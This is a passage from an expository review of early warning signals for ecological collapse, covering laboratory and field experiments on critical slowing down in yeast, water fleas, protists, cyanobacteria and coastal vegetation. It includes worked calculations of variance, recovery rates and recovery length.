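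N(t+1) = N(t) × exp[r(1 − N(t)/K)],

and a small deviation from K shrinks by a factor of 1 − r at each step. The recovery rate is simply r, the growth rate at low density, so recovery has to slow once heat reduces growth. The population meanwhile stays at K, so in this model a count gives no warning and recovery gives a good one.

The flasks themselves provide little evidence about what happens as warming approaches the limit. Cultures at 30 and 35°C were already past the threshold, and 15°C is on the cold side of the optimum, so only the six flasks at 20 and 25°C are relevant. The three flasks at each temperature also seem to have shared one water bath, so a fault in a bath would have affected all three. Because of the weekly removals, the cultures would die out at a temperature somewhat below the one where growth stops, since a sparse culture that loses 40% every seven days has to grow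 by about 7.6% a day to keep up. Jarvis and colleagues describe their work as the first observation of critical slowing down caused by warming. Their data better support their more cautious statement that testing for it in the experimental populations would take data from more temperatures between the optimum and the threshold.

A warming experiment with proper controls was less encouraging. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025) analysed eight populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna* that were exposed to a gut parasite. Four stayed at 10°C, which is too cold for the parasite to spread. The other four warmed by 0.5°C every 15 days. On day 60 they reached 12°C, the temperature at which a disease model predicts an epidemic will start. Theory predicts the same slowing before an outbreak as before a collapse.

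Variance rose significantly before day 60 in two of the four warmed populations and in one of the four controls. That control had a tau of 0.77, higher than the 0.71 for the coefficient of variation in diluted yeast. A high tau is therefore weak evidence of a coming decline unless one knows how often it appears under stable conditions. The yeast controls showed no trend, and each day's statistics came from many replicates. Jarvis-Cross and colleagues instead had to use overlapping windows along each record, so successive values shared much of their data.

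The experimenters suspect that sampling caused much of the problem. They examined 12 animals per population every third day, and no control sample contained more than two infected animals before day 60. At such low counts, going from no infected animals to an occasional one is enough to raise both the mean and the variance. In simulations that counted every animal, a warmed population had a stronger upward trend in variance than an unwarmed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the simulations included the experiment's sampling, this fell to 46%. Better sampling would have helped, but the trend in variance was a weak warning even when every animal was counted.

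### Gradual and sudden causes

*Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment* (Cerini, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) compared a gradual cause of decline with a sudden one in *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled animal that divides about once a day. Ten populations received increasing doses of copper over ten days, ten received five predatory flatworms all at once, and ten were controls. A camera on a robotic arm filmed each population every three hours.

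With copper, the coefficient of variation diverged from that of the controls about 26 hours before collapse, which the researchers defined as a fall below 10% of the earlier abundance. The decline in numbers became detectable only about 10 hours before collapse. With flatworm predators, numbers began to fall immediately. The coefficient of variation was erratic and differed from that of the controls as soon as the predators arrived, so it gave no advance warning. Cerini and colleagues excluded two populations that survived the flatworms and one control that collapsed for unknown reasons. Copper and the predators differed both in how they killed and in how suddenly they were added, so the experiment can't show whether slowly added predators would have produced a warning.

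Simulations can separate the effect of a decline's speed from that of its cause. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, increased the harvest of model populations at ten different speeds, with 100 populations at each, and kept another 100 unharvested. When they analysed only the last 240 time points before each collapse, faster change gave stronger trends in the indicators, because a population whose harvest increases slowly hardly moves towards the threshold in that time. When they used the whole record, the trends were easier to see in slow declines, which left longer records. The main exception was the standard deviation in the model with a transcritical threshold, where speed had little effect.

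A manager with 20 years of data on a slowly declining fishery may see no warning, even though the full decline would eventually produce a clear one. However, record length doesn't explain the difference between the two yeast groups, because the sucrose group took four days longer to collapse and still gave the weaker warning.

Experiments on protists have directly varied the speed of environmental change, some by reducing food at fast, medium and slow rates. In *Effect of habitat quality and phenotypic variation*, Clements, Baruah and Ozgul (2021) instead exposed three populations of the ciliate *Askenasia volvox*, which differed in their physical traits, to no warming, slow warming or fast warming in habitats of two quality levels. The warming treatment and habitat quality affected how well abundance-based warnings worked more than the differences between populations did. A false-alarm rate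 measured at one speed of warming in one kind of habitat may therefore not hold for the same species under other conditions.

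## Water fleas starved to extinction, with fed populations as controls

Two years before the yeast study, John Drake and Blaine Griffen published *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010), which reports a much slower experiment on the water flea *Daphnia magna*, a crustacean a few millimetres long that feeds on algae. They starved 30 populations to extinction and gave another 30 a constant supply of food, counting all of them about once a week. They cut the starved group's food by 25% roughly every month, starting on day 154.

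| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 to about 100 | Populations boom, then decline |
| 154 | First food cut |
| 161 | Earliest warning |
| 271 | Best estimate of the threshold |
| 297 | Average extinction date in the starved group |
| 316 | Latest date for the threshold |
| 416 | Last starved population dies |

In the University of Georgia's *Study may help predict extinction tipping point for species*, Drake called this the first experimental demonstration of critical slowing down (CSD) in a biological system. Wissel's preliminary work on rotifers arguably came first, but it had far fewer controls than the 30 in Drake's experiment. Drake was modest about the result's implications: "We have shown that CSD can happen in populations – that is all."

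### Dating the threshold

Drake and Griffen inferred the threshold from the counts because nobody mapped stable and unstable densities for the water fleas. Past the threshold, a population can't replace its losses at any density, so each count should on average be lower than the last. They estimated growth rates from successive counts, smoothed them over time and looked for the day when growth fell below replacement and stayed there. This gave day 271, with day 316, about three water-flea generations later, as the latest possibility.

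The method could easily put the threshold too early. A viable population also shrinks when its food declines, because it settles at a lower number. If the number of animals fell in proportion to a ration that shrank by a quarter each month, it would drop by at least 6% a week. The growth ratio would then stay below 1 for months, even though at any point the population could have lived indefinitely on its current ration.

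### Four statistics and two ways of combining them

The researchers calculated four ensemble statistics for each group: the coefficient of variation, skewness, autocorrelation and spatial correlation, which compares counts from different places.

They then combined the four statistics into composite indices. Adding statistics together helps when they all carry the same signal. If each rises by one standard deviation and their errors are independent, the sum rises four times as much as a single statistic while its error only doubles, so the signal is twice as large relative to the error. But if only one statistic carries the signal, adding the other three makes it half as large relative to the error.

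The first index measured how far the starved populations had moved away from the fed ones. The second compared the starved populations only with their own past. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, explain the calculation, which they later reused on protists. One subtracts each statistic's long-run average, divides by its long-run standard deviation, and adds up the results. The sum counts as a warning when it exceeds its own running mean by one or two standard deviations.

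Drake and Griffen report that all four statistics showed evidence of the approaching threshold as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, beforehand. The fed populations showed no such pattern. That would be a long warning for a conservation manager, so it matters what caused the statistics to change.

### A warning one week after the first food cut

The earliest warning came on day 161, 110 days before day 271. The researchers had first cut the food on day 154, one week, or half a generation, before the warning. The animals were still getting three quarters of their original ration when it came.

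The theory allows for an early signal. Near a transcritical threshold, recovery slows steadily over the whole approach, so even the first cut in food should have slowed it somewhat. But slower recovery takes time to enlarge the differences between populations. In the simple model from the first section, halving the weekly recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the standard deviation across populations by only about 15% after one week, and the first cut surely slowed recovery by less than that. With 30 populations, the standard error of a standard deviation is about 13%, so even a 15% increase would be hard to tell from chance.

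Hunger could act much faster. Populations with more animals, or more young ones, might run short of food first, which would widen the spread of counts among populations within days. If the average count fell by a fifth, the coefficient of variation would rise by a quarter even if the spread stayed the same. These effects seem to me a more likely cause of the early change in the statistics than critical slowing down.

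The 110-day lead time would then mostly measure how slowly the researchers starved the animals. If they had made the same cuts half as fast, an alarm triggered by the first cut would have come about twice as long before the threshold. Moving the threshold from day 271 to day 316 would also lengthen the warning to 155 days, without any change in the statistics.

The fed populations can't show whether hunger or the approaching threshold raised the index. They rule out causes that affected both groups, such as a change in the laboratory's temperature or the ageing of the cultures. But every population was either fully fed or on its way to extinction, so hunger and the approach of the threshold always occurred together. To separate them, researchers would need a third group whose food they cut once and then held at three quarters of the original ration. Those animals would be stressed but in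 no danger of crossing the threshold. If their index rose as much as the starved group's did on day 161, a manager could conclude from such a rise that conditions had worsened, but not that extinction was coming.

The yeast experiment had groups like this. Populations at a dilution factor of 750 were losing far more cells than those at 250, yet they persisted, and their fluctuations had not grown much. Simulations of disease control provide a similar test, because a disease also dies out through a transcritical threshold. *The problem of detrending when analysing potential indicators of disease elimination* compares a disease driven to elimination with one whose decline stalls before elimination and one whose transmission never changes. Across many simulated runs, the coefficient of variation behaved very differently in the three cases, and the point where progress stalled was easy to see.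 The statistic can therefore in principle distinguish a population heading for its threshold from one pushed only part of the way, although it levelled off a little after the threshold.

Detecting stress is still useful, but there are easier ways than counting 30 populations. In the copper experiment described in the previous section, Cerini and colleagues found that the animals' movement slowed as part of a predictable sequence of responses to the pollutant. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe a substantial gap between detecting a change and predicting what will happen and when. The water-flea warning on day 161 was a sign of change, not a prediction of the outcome or its timing.

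### Shrinking and extinct populations

The later part of the signal has a different weakness, because many populations had probably died out by then. The starved populations went extinct on day 297 on average, with a standard error of 16.4 days, which implies a standard deviation of about 90 days across the 30 populations. If the extinction dates followed a bell curve, about 12 of the 30 would have died out before day 271.

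The extinction dates can't have followed a bell curve exactly, because that would put about three extinctions after day 416, when the last one occurred. But some populations certainly died out before day 271. If all 30 had died out between days 271 and 416, with an average of 297, the standard deviation could have been at most about 57 days, and it was larger than that. Either some populations died out by chance before the threshold, or the threshold came at different times for different populations, in which case a single date describes them poorly.

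Counting extinct populations as zeros can by itself produce a warning. If all the surviving populations were the same size, the coefficient of variation would be 0.33 with three of 30 populations extinct and 0.82 with 12 extinct. Autocorrelation also rises, because an extinct population stays at zero from week to week. Leaving out the extinct populations avoids this, but the statistics then describe a shrinking group of unusually hardy survivors.

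Shrinking numbers also raise the coefficient of variation before anything dies. In a small population, much of the noise comes from chance in individual births and deaths, and the variance of these shocks is proportional to the population size N. Slower recovery multiplies their effect, so the variance of the counts is roughly proportional to N/r, where r is the recovery rate. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

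coefficient of variation ∝ 1/√(rN).

If N and r both halve, the coefficient doubles, and the fall in numbers and the slowing contribute equally to the increase. *Which System Variables Carry Robust Early Signs of Upcoming Phase Transition?* plots the raw variance to avoid this kind of confusion. That wouldn't have helped much here, because N and r tend to fall in proportion near a transcritical threshold. N/r then stays the same, so the raw variance might not rise at all.

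### Why the index without controls failed

The second index, which used only the starved group's own past, gave no clear signal. Drake and Griffen attribute this to the period before the first food cut. During roughly the first 100 days, the populations boomed and then declined, and the statistics changed a great deal. An index that compares the present with its own history counts those changes as normal variation.

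As a hypothetical example, suppose that a statistic averages 0.8 for the first 14 weeks, then settles at 0.3 for the eight weeks before the food cut. Its mean over the 22 weeks is 0.62 and its standard deviation is 0.24, so an alarm set at two standard deviations above the mean goes off at 1.10. The statistic could double from 0.3 to 0.6 during starvation and still be below its long-run average. Controls largely solve this problem because fed populations that went through the same boom and decline provide a comparison for every week.

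Without controls, the obvious remedy is to discard the early weeks, as Clements and Ozgul did with their protists. In the water-flea experiment, this would have left a baseline of about eight weekly counts, or four generations. A standard deviation estimated from eight independent counts has a standard error of about 27%, and successive counts of the same populations are not independent. Getting a baseline is harder still in wild populations, because people often start monitoring them only after becoming worried about them, when a settled baseline may no longer be available.

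Clements and Ozgul point out that even a stable population's index will eventually pass two standard deviations by chance. If weekly values were independent and followed a bell curve, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 31% over 16 weeks and 70% over a year. Correlation between weeks lowers these figures, but an alarm rule still has to account for the planned length of monitoring.

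### What one population would have shown

A manager usually has one population, so the records of individual starved populations are a more realistic test than the group statistics. The ecologist Carl Boettiger, who worked through the data and the paper's supplement in an open laboratory notebook, reported in *Warning Signals in Ecological Systems* (2011) that only the coefficient of variation, which shrinking numbers inflate, did better than chance on single populations. It caught about two thirds of the collapses.

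Each of these tests used 16 counts taken between the first food cut and the estimated threshold. A rolling window of eight counts gives nine successive estimates, of which only the first and last share no data. Boettiger also noticed that the researchers chose to analyse the raw counts after finding that these classified the populations better than detrended counts did. That choice makes the reported success rates somewhat optimistic.

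Boettiger's own method did no better across the whole group. He fitted each of the 30 starved populations with a model in which stability could change over time. In *tuesday 6* (Boettiger, 2012), the fitted trend points towards a threshold in 13 populations and away from it in 17, about what chance would give. These are unpublished working notes, and the model assumed a fold bifurcation, so the results are weak evidence that no signal existed. The results do suggest that 16 weekly counts are too few to find one reliably.

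Boettiger and Hastings (2012) reanalysed one of these populations in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, choosing it because its variance rose before the crash. They fitted two models to its counts, one stable and one approaching a fold, and simulated 500 records from each. With false alarms in 5% of the stable records, the trend in variance detected 5% of the crashes, which is no better than chance. Comparing how well the two models fitted each record detected 34%. Detecting 90% of the crashes meant false alarms in 81% of the stable records with variance and 35% with the model comparison.

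These rates come from simulated populations that followed the model, which should have made detection easier. Boettiger had noted a year earlier that the 30 fed populations could be used to estimate a false-alarm rate without assuming that populations follow the model, but the published analysis relied on simulations.

### A gradual threshold

Boettiger and colleagues classify the extinction as a transcritical transition. This fits the biology, because female water fleas can reproduce without mating, so a few survivors can rebuild a population if there is enough food. The classification also means that the animals were already scarce when they reached the threshold.

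The experiment therefore can't show whether the same statistics would warn of a sudden collapse from high numbers, as at the fold in yeast. In *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) studied models that change smoothly, with no threshold. Variance and autocorrelation in these models rise to a rounded peak and then fall, whereas the peak near a true threshold is sharp. Someone who had seen only the first half of the rise couldn't tell which kind of peak would follow.

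## Measuring recovery after deliberate disturbances

Sixteen weekly counts of one water-flea population were too few to show whether its natural fluctuations had slowed. An experimenter who can handle the population can instead remove a known share of it, time its recovery, and repeat this as she raises the driver. If recovery is slowing, each one should take longer than the last. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* (van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues, 2017) calls this the most reliable way to identify critical slowing down, because variance and autocorrelation measure it only indirectly.

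The best-known test is *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (2012). Annelies Veraart and colleagues repeatedly diluted cyanobacteria, photosynthetic bacteria common in lakes, under increasingly bright light.

### From a return curve to a recovery rate

Close to a stable state, a deviation shrinks by the same proportion each day. If its size is d₁ at time t₁ and d₂ at time t₂, the recovery rate is

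r = (ln d₁ − ln d₂) / (t₂ − t₁).

Suppose a culture settles at 100 milligrams per litre and the experimenter removes 10%. She measures 94 after one day and 98 after three. The deviations are 6 and 2, so the recovery rate r is ln(6/2)/2, or 0.55 per day, and the return time, 1/r, is 1.8 days. Later, in brighter light, the culture settles at 80. After another 10% removal, she measures 73 after one day and 74.6 after three. The deviations are 7 and 5.4, so r is 0.13 per day and the return time is 7.7 days.

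Estimating the recovery rate from two readings is risky because the estimate depends heavily on the settled level. If the first culture settles at 101, the same readings give 0.42 per day, and if it settles at 99, they give 0.80. Researchers therefore usually fit an exponential curve to many readings, and need to keep recording until the curve flattens.

In the simple model from the first section, with a known settled level and no measurement error, a disturbance d times as large as the standard deviation of the natural fluctuations adds as much information about the recovery rate as d²/2 return times of passive recording. If a culture normally fluctuates by 2%, removing 10% of it gives d = 5 and adds the equivalent of 12.5 return times. Recording for three return times after the removal therefore gives about five times as much information as passive recording for the same period. This reduces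 the standard error of the recovery rate from about 82% of the rate to 36%, so detecting a halving with confidence still takes several recoveries. A disturbance no larger than the natural fluctuations adds little, equivalent to at most half a return time.

Experimenters also know the size of a disturbance they cause themselves, so they are less likely than observers who track variance to mistake stronger random shocks for slower recovery.

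### Two states in bright light

Cyanobacteria need light, but too much of it damages their photosynthetic machinery. According to *Network resilience* (2020), cells can move away from bright light, and they shade one another when they can't. A dense culture can therefore survive light that would kill a sparse one. If the dense culture loses too many cells, the rest get more light, suffer more damage and grow more slowly, which leads to further losses.

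Van der Bolt and van Nes (2021), in *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, model this in a chemostat, a vessel in which fresh medium continually flows in and washes cells out. Light enters from one side and dims exponentially as it crosses five centimetres of culture, faster if the culture is dense. Growth is fastest at a light level of 150 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, the unit for every light level below, and declines on either side. The culture persists if growth, averaged across the vessel, matches a loss rate of 0.4 per day. Their parameters give these results:

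| Light level | Settled biomass, grams per cubic metre | Smallest biomass that survives | Recovery rate, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 477 | 20.4 | 3.7 | 0.19 |
| 800 | 21.8 | 11.6 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 0.06 |

The culture collapses at a light level of about 1,050, where the stable and unstable states meet. The settled biomass hardly changes before the collapse, but the recovery rate falls by about 70% between the first and last rows of the table.

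The real culture started at a light level of 477. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2024) reanalysed the data in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* and report that the light rose by 23 units a day, with a reading every five minutes for almost 29 days. The instruments measured how strongly the culture dimmed the light passing through it, which indicates its density. The dilutions cut the record into six segments, averaging just under five days each. Recovery slowed as the light increased, and the population collapsed when it reached 1,091. The actual threshold was probably somewhat lower, because the light kept rising while the culture was responding.

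*Data from hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* describes a separate experiment that supports the idea that light-stressed cyanobacteria have two stable states. The population showed hysteresis, recovering late when conditions improved. But the cells also adapted to bright light during the experiment, departed from the path that theory predicted and avoided extinction. Successive recovery times are comparable only if the organisms respond to light in the same way throughout, and cyanobacteria may not do so over several weeks.

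### Passive indicators in the same record

The thousands of readings in the cyanobacteria record are less useful for passive indicators than their number suggests, because readings five minutes apart are nearly identical however stable the culture is. With the model's recovery rates, the autocorrelation between successive readings would be 0.9993 at a light level of 477 and 0.9998 at 1,000. A little measurement error would hide that difference, so an analyst has to use more widely spaced readings, which leaves far fewer of them.

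Zhuge and colleagues used the record to compare ways of predicting where the collapse would occur. Their neural network, trained on simulated tipping points, had an average error of 3.8% and did better than a standard autocorrelation method in every case. However, all seven test series came from this one collapse, and the last began at a light level of 1,025, only 6% below the point of collapse.

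Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) applied a different indicator in *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping*. It measures how poorly a small set of simple growth and decay patterns describes how the system changes from one moment to the next. The indicator rose before the collapse, but a rise in one record does not show how often it would rise in a healthy culture.

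Neither reanalysis cleanly tests passive monitoring, because the record includes the dilutions. Unless an analyst removes the population's slow recovery after each dilution from the data, it raises the autocorrelation, and the supposedly passive indicator partly measures the same recoveries.

### Disturbances that are too large or too frequent

The formula for r works only for small deviations. A larger loss brings the population closer to the unstable state, where the pull back towards the stable state is weaker. In van der Bolt and van Nes's model, a culture that loses 10% of its biomass at a light level of 477 starts to return at 0.16 per day, a little below its true recovery rate of 0.19. At a light level of 1,000, the same loss takes the culture halfway to the unstable state, and it starts to return at only 0.03 per day, about half the true rate.

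A fixed 10% removal would therefore exaggerate the slowing in this model. The exaggeration could be useful to a manager because it comes from the shrinking basin. Dai and colleagues showed in yeast that recovery rate and basin size can change by very different amounts, and recovery from a moderately large disturbance depends on both. But the measured rate is no longer a pure measure of critical slowing down, and researchers can't compare it with rates from disturbances of another size.

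Disturbing the system too often causes the opposite error. Suppose a culture would settle at 100 and recovers at 0.2 per day, and an experimenter removes 10% of it every five days. After several rounds, it recovers only to 94.5 before each removal. If the experimenter takes 94.5 as the settled level, readings from just after the removal and two days later give a recovery rate of 0.37 per day, almost twice the true one. A culture that recovers at 1 per day has almost fully recovered within five days, so the same method measures its rate accurately. A schedule that works well at the start of an experiment can therefore hide much of the slowing later. The obvious remedy is to wait longer between disturbances as recovery slows, while holding the driver constant so that the settled level doesn't move.

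### Using large disturbances to forecast the threshold

Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu (2018), in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, deliberately used large disturbances. They grew yeast in sucrose at dilution factors of 1,200 and 1,300, starting populations at various densities below the stable density. They estimated how fast a population grew at each density as it recovered.

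At every density, growth was slower at a dilution factor of 1,300 than at 1,200. For each density, the researchers extrapolated this decline to the dilution factor at which growth would stop. These points formed a forecast of the bifurcation diagram, with the fold at a dilution factor of 1,582. In their experiments, populations survived at 1,400 and died out at 1,600, so the fold was between those values.

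This method can also identify the kind of threshold, which slow recovery alone cannot do. Growth was fastest at about 40,000 cells per microlitre, so as dilution increased, that was the last density at which the population could replace its losses. A last sustainable density so far above zero indicates a fold, whereas near a transcritical threshold it would be close to zero.

With only two dilution factors, however, the forecast is sensitive to small errors. A straight line that reaches zero at 1,582 implies that growth slowed by about a quarter between 1,200 and 1,300. A 5% error in the rate at 1,300 would move the forecast to about 1,535 or 1,645. The method also works only for densities that the disturbed populations pass through, so forecasting the dangerous part of the diagram requires pushing populations towards it.

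### Clipped marshes and cleared seagrass

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly compared places under different amounts of stress instead of following one place as stress increases. In *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation*, van Belzen, van de Koppel and colleagues (2017) moved tussocks of cordgrass to six heights on the shore at each of two Dutch marshes, so that lower tussocks spent more time underwater. They clipped some tussocks to the ground and, about four months later, compared the regrown biomass with the biomass of unclipped tussocks. If a clipped tussock regrows a fraction f of the unclipped biomass in time t, its recovery rate is −ln(1 − f)/t, so a tussock that regrows half in 104 days has a recovery rate of 0.0067 per day.

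Recovery slowed with flooding at both Dutch sites and in a similar test with bulrushes in the United States. But flooding explained only 18% and 28% of the variation between tussocks at the Dutch sites. It explained 66% in the American test, but all the clipped plants there grew in one structure and all the unclipped ones in another, so any difference between the structures could have affected the result.

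The researchers also timed natural recoveries in about 25 years of aerial photographs of the Dutch marshes. Averaged over areas with similar flooding, recovery slowed steadily along the whole flooding gradient, and flooding explained 83% of the variation at one site and 59% at the other. Two passive indicators from the photographs, the variance between patches and the similarity of neighbouring patches, rose significantly at only one site and changed little until plants were underwater about a third of the time. In this comparison, the most direct in the field, measured recovery was the better indicator.

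It is less clear that the plants recovered more slowly because they were near a threshold. Plants that spend half the day underwater may grow slowly whether or not a threshold is near, and clipping a plant to the ground is a large disturbance, while the theory of critical slowing down concerns small ones. The photographs provide separate evidence of a threshold, because at intermediate levels of flooding they show either dense vegetation or nearly bare mud, with little in between.

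*Evidence for 'critical slowing down' in seagrass* describes a similar pattern on the tidal flats of the Banc d'Arguin in Mauritania. Cleared patches of seagrass recovered more slowly higher on the shore, where even small clearings took longer to recover than large ones lower down. In the highest zone, the larger clearing had not recovered after three and a half years. The researchers suspected that they had nearly tipped the seagrass there into another state.

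### The danger of the test itself

A deliberate disturbance is most likely to cause a collapse near the tipping point, where measuring recovery would be most valuable. In the cyanobacteria model, a culture can survive losing almost half its biomass at a light level of 800, but only a fifth at 1,000. A 25% dilution would therefore be safe at 800 but fatal at 1,000. Smaller dilutions are safer but provide less information. Because the information grows with the square of the disturbance's size, a 5% removal adds only a quarter as much as a 10% removal.

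One way to limit the damage is to disturb a small area severely and leave the rest alone. Van de Leemput and colleagues tested this in simulated landscapes, using the harvest model from the first section with organisms that spread between neighbouring places. They removed all organisms from 1% or 5% of the landscape, and the cleared area generally took longer to fill as harvest increased. Because recovery depends on organisms moving in from outside, the researchers avoid calling the delay critical slowing down.

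Even a small clearing can be dangerous if organisms spread slowly. In continuous landscapes, the bare area sometimes expanded until the whole landscape collapsed, even though the harvest rate was still below the tipping point. Larger clearings caused collapse at lower harvest rates. In landscapes made of separate patches, a cleared patch could also stay empty without affecting the rest. Recovery slowed before either outcome, but the slowing showed how close the landscape was to not recovering from that particular clearing. That could happen well before the landscape would have collapsed without a clearing.

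Experimenters also have to choose which part of the system's recovery to time. In the mixed yeast populations studied by Chen and colleagues, the return time of a single strain did not increase significantly even though the mixture as a whole was slowing down. A lake manager who removes algae and times their return could likewise miss the slowdown if the fish are the slow part of the system.

Recovery can speed up even where a basin does not narrow. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe theoretical work on stick-slip motion, in which a surface repeatedly sticks and then slides. In this work, the response to random shocks gets faster before the transition. They also cite a physical experiment that reproduced the effect.

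## Warning signals in space and recovery length

Measuring recovery time requires repeated visits, and each recovery takes longer as a tipping point nears. Surveying many places at once could be much quicker. If a forest or coast contains many patches that fluctuate separately, the differences between them on one day provide the same information as one patch's fluctuations over many years. Lei Dai told MIT News, in *Early warning signs of population collapse*, that satellite images or a field survey could supply such data.

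### When a survey can replace a long record

Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for skilful spatial and temporal tipping point early warning signals*, simulated a ring of ten places approaching a fold. They varied how fast the outside pressure rose and how strongly neighbours affected one another. Even with the best window, indicators calculated over time worked only if the system responded about ten times faster than the pressure changed. With no links between places, indicators calculated across space still had some skill when the two speeds were about equal. A survey across space measures the system's current state, without the averaging over past conditions that a rolling window involves.

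Clarke and colleagues expect spatial indicators to suit forests, which respond slowly to climate change and where distant areas fluctuate more or less independently. But places can differ permanently, as flasks in an ensemble can, and this inflates the spatial variance. For example, a shallow bay may always hold more algae than open water. If the pressure is stronger in some places than others, the variance can also change for reasons unrelated to stability.

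### How movement hides the signal

Movement between patches spreads a disturbance to the neighbours and weakens it where it began. The simple model from the first section can show how much this matters. Suppose that each patch in a long row keeps a fraction λ of its deviation each day. Half of its organisms then move, a quarter to each neighbour, and every patch receives its own random shock of variance σ². The variance within a patch settles at

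V = (σ²/2) × [1/√(1 − λ) + 1/√(1 + λ)].

The table compares this with an isolated patch. It also gives the recovery length, the distance from a patch with very poor conditions over which density returns to normal.

| λ | Variance if isolated, as a multiple of σ² | Variance if linked | Lag-1 autocorrelation if linked | Recovery length, in patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
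| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 5.4 | 0.87 | 5.0 |

From the first row to the second, the variance roughly quadruples in an isolated patch but less than doubles in a linked one. The lag-1 autocorrelation of a linked patch is also well below λ, because some of each day's deviation spreads to neighboring patches by the next day.

Linked patches become more alike near a threshold, so surveying them provides less information. If the correlation between patches falls exponentially over the recovery length, 40 patches in a row estimate the variance about as precisely as 38 independent patches at λ = 0.5, but only about as precisely as eight at λ = 0.99. In simulations by Clarke and colleagues, spatial indicators had no skill once correlations extended across the whole area. A fish population that mixes throughout a lake is effectively one patch, so setting more traps does not add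 independent patches.

### Linked yeast populations

The MIT group tested these ideas with the yeast in which they had measured a fold bifurcation. In *Slower recovery in space before collapse of connected populations* (2013), Dai, Korolev and Gore linked populations in a row of test tubes by moving a fixed percentage of each population to the adjacent tubes at the end of every day. Two indicators based on fluctuations increased before the linked populations collapsed, but by less than in isolated populations. The researchers suggest that movement between tubes may have reduced local variation.

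In the model above, if the recovery rate falls to a sixteenth of its original value as the threshold nears, the standard deviation quadruples in isolated patches but only doubles in linked ones. An alarm level based on isolated populations could therefore be reached very late in linked ones, or not at all.

The group then proposed recovery length as an alternative. They added a bad habitat at the edge of the linked populations. Only one in 2,500 cells in it survived from one day to the next. Isolated yeast had collapsed at a dilution factor of about 1,600 in the earlier experiment, so a population in the bad habitat would probably have died out without immigrants. Neighbouring populations lost cells to it and received few in return, which lowered their density. Density was closer to normal further away, and the recovery length was the distance it took to return to normal.

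Density approaches its normal level gradually, so a measurement needs a convention for when it has recovered. As with return time, one convention is the distance over which the shortfall shrinks to 1/e of its starting size. If the shortfall is d₁ at distance s₁ from the bad habitat and d₂ at distance s₂, the recovery length is

ℓ = (s₂ − s₁) / (ln d₁ − ln d₂).

Suppose yeast far from the bad habitat settles at a density of 100, in arbitrary units. The density is 60 one tube away from the bad habitat and 90 three tubes away. The shortfalls are 40 and 10, so the recovery length ℓ is 2/ln 4, or 1.4 tubes. After conditions worsen everywhere, the distant yeast settles at 80, and the densities at the same two places are 40 and 54. The shortfalls are now 40 and 26, so ℓ is 4.6 tubes. The recovery length has more than tripled, although the density of the distant yeast has fallen by only a fifth.

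In the yeast experiment, recovery length increased substantially before collapse, and Dai and colleagues concluded that it could give a better warning than fluctuations in linked populations. This is consistent with the model, in which recovery length grows 2.7-fold as λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while the standard deviation of a linked patch grows by only about a third. Recovery length also comes from an average pattern, so a run of stronger random shocks doesn't lengthen it, although the shocks make it harder to measure.

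Recovery length can also give false alarms. Clarke and colleagues derive a correlation length of √(D/r) for their model, where r is the recovery rate and D measures how readily disturbances spread, and the recovery length follows the same formula. It therefore doubles if recovery becomes four times slower or if organisms spread four times as readily. If hungry animals travel further in search of food, an ecologist could mistake the resulting increase in recovery length for a loss of stability.

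Measuring recovery length also requires a long row of patches. About 5% of the shortfall in density remains after three recovery lengths, so at λ = 0.99 density in the model is close to normal only after about 15 patches of otherwise uniform habitat. In a short row, even the furthest population may be below its normal density, and treating that density as normal leads to an underestimate of the recovery length. This error grows as collapse approaches, much as disturbing a culture too often hides its slowing recovery.

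### Canopies on rocky shores

Rindi (2016), in *Vectors of change leading to tipping points in marine benthic ecosystems*, tested recovery length on the seashore. The seaweed *Cystoseira amentacea* forms dense canopies on rocky shores and shelters many other species. Where the canopy disappears, a low mat of algae called turf can replace it. Rindi damaged canopies and measured how far turf spread from badly degraded patches into neighbouring areas with more canopy. Turf spread further when the neighbouring areas had less canopy.

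Recovery length had a slightly different meaning on the shore, where Rindi measured how far a competitor, turf, invaded, than in yeast, where the researchers measured how far a shortage of cells extended. A thinner canopy leaves more light and bare rock for turf, so turf might spread further into it whether or not a tipping point is near.

For *Experimental evidence of spatial signatures of approaching regime shifts in macroalgal canopies* (2018), Rindi, Dal Bello and Benedetti-Cecchi ran a two-year experiment in which they removed different amounts of canopy, from none to all, along different transects. They estimated the tipping point at about 75% canopy loss. Spatial variance, skewness and the share of variance in broad patches rose as they removed more canopy, then fell or levelled off beyond the tipping point. The correlation between neighbouring places did not rise.

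The rise and fall in variance look like the pattern that theory predicts, but the changing proportions of canopy and turf could also produce them, even if recovery has not slowed down. If each spot on the rock has either canopy or turf, and a fraction p has turf, the variance between spots is p(1 − p). This is 0.09 when a tenth of the spots have turf, peaks at 0.25 when half do, and returns to zero when turf covers everything.

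Results from seagrass raise further doubts about the statistical indicators. In *Spatial signatures of an approaching regime shift in Posidonia oceanica meadows*, Rindi, Mintrone and colleagues (2024) thinned seagrass by 0 to 100% beside areas of dead seagrass where turf had already settled. Recovery length again increased with thinning. But spatial variance and broad-scale patchiness, which had risen on the rocky shore, gave no useful signal, and skewness fell instead of rising. Neighbour correlation failed as a warning signal in both experiments.

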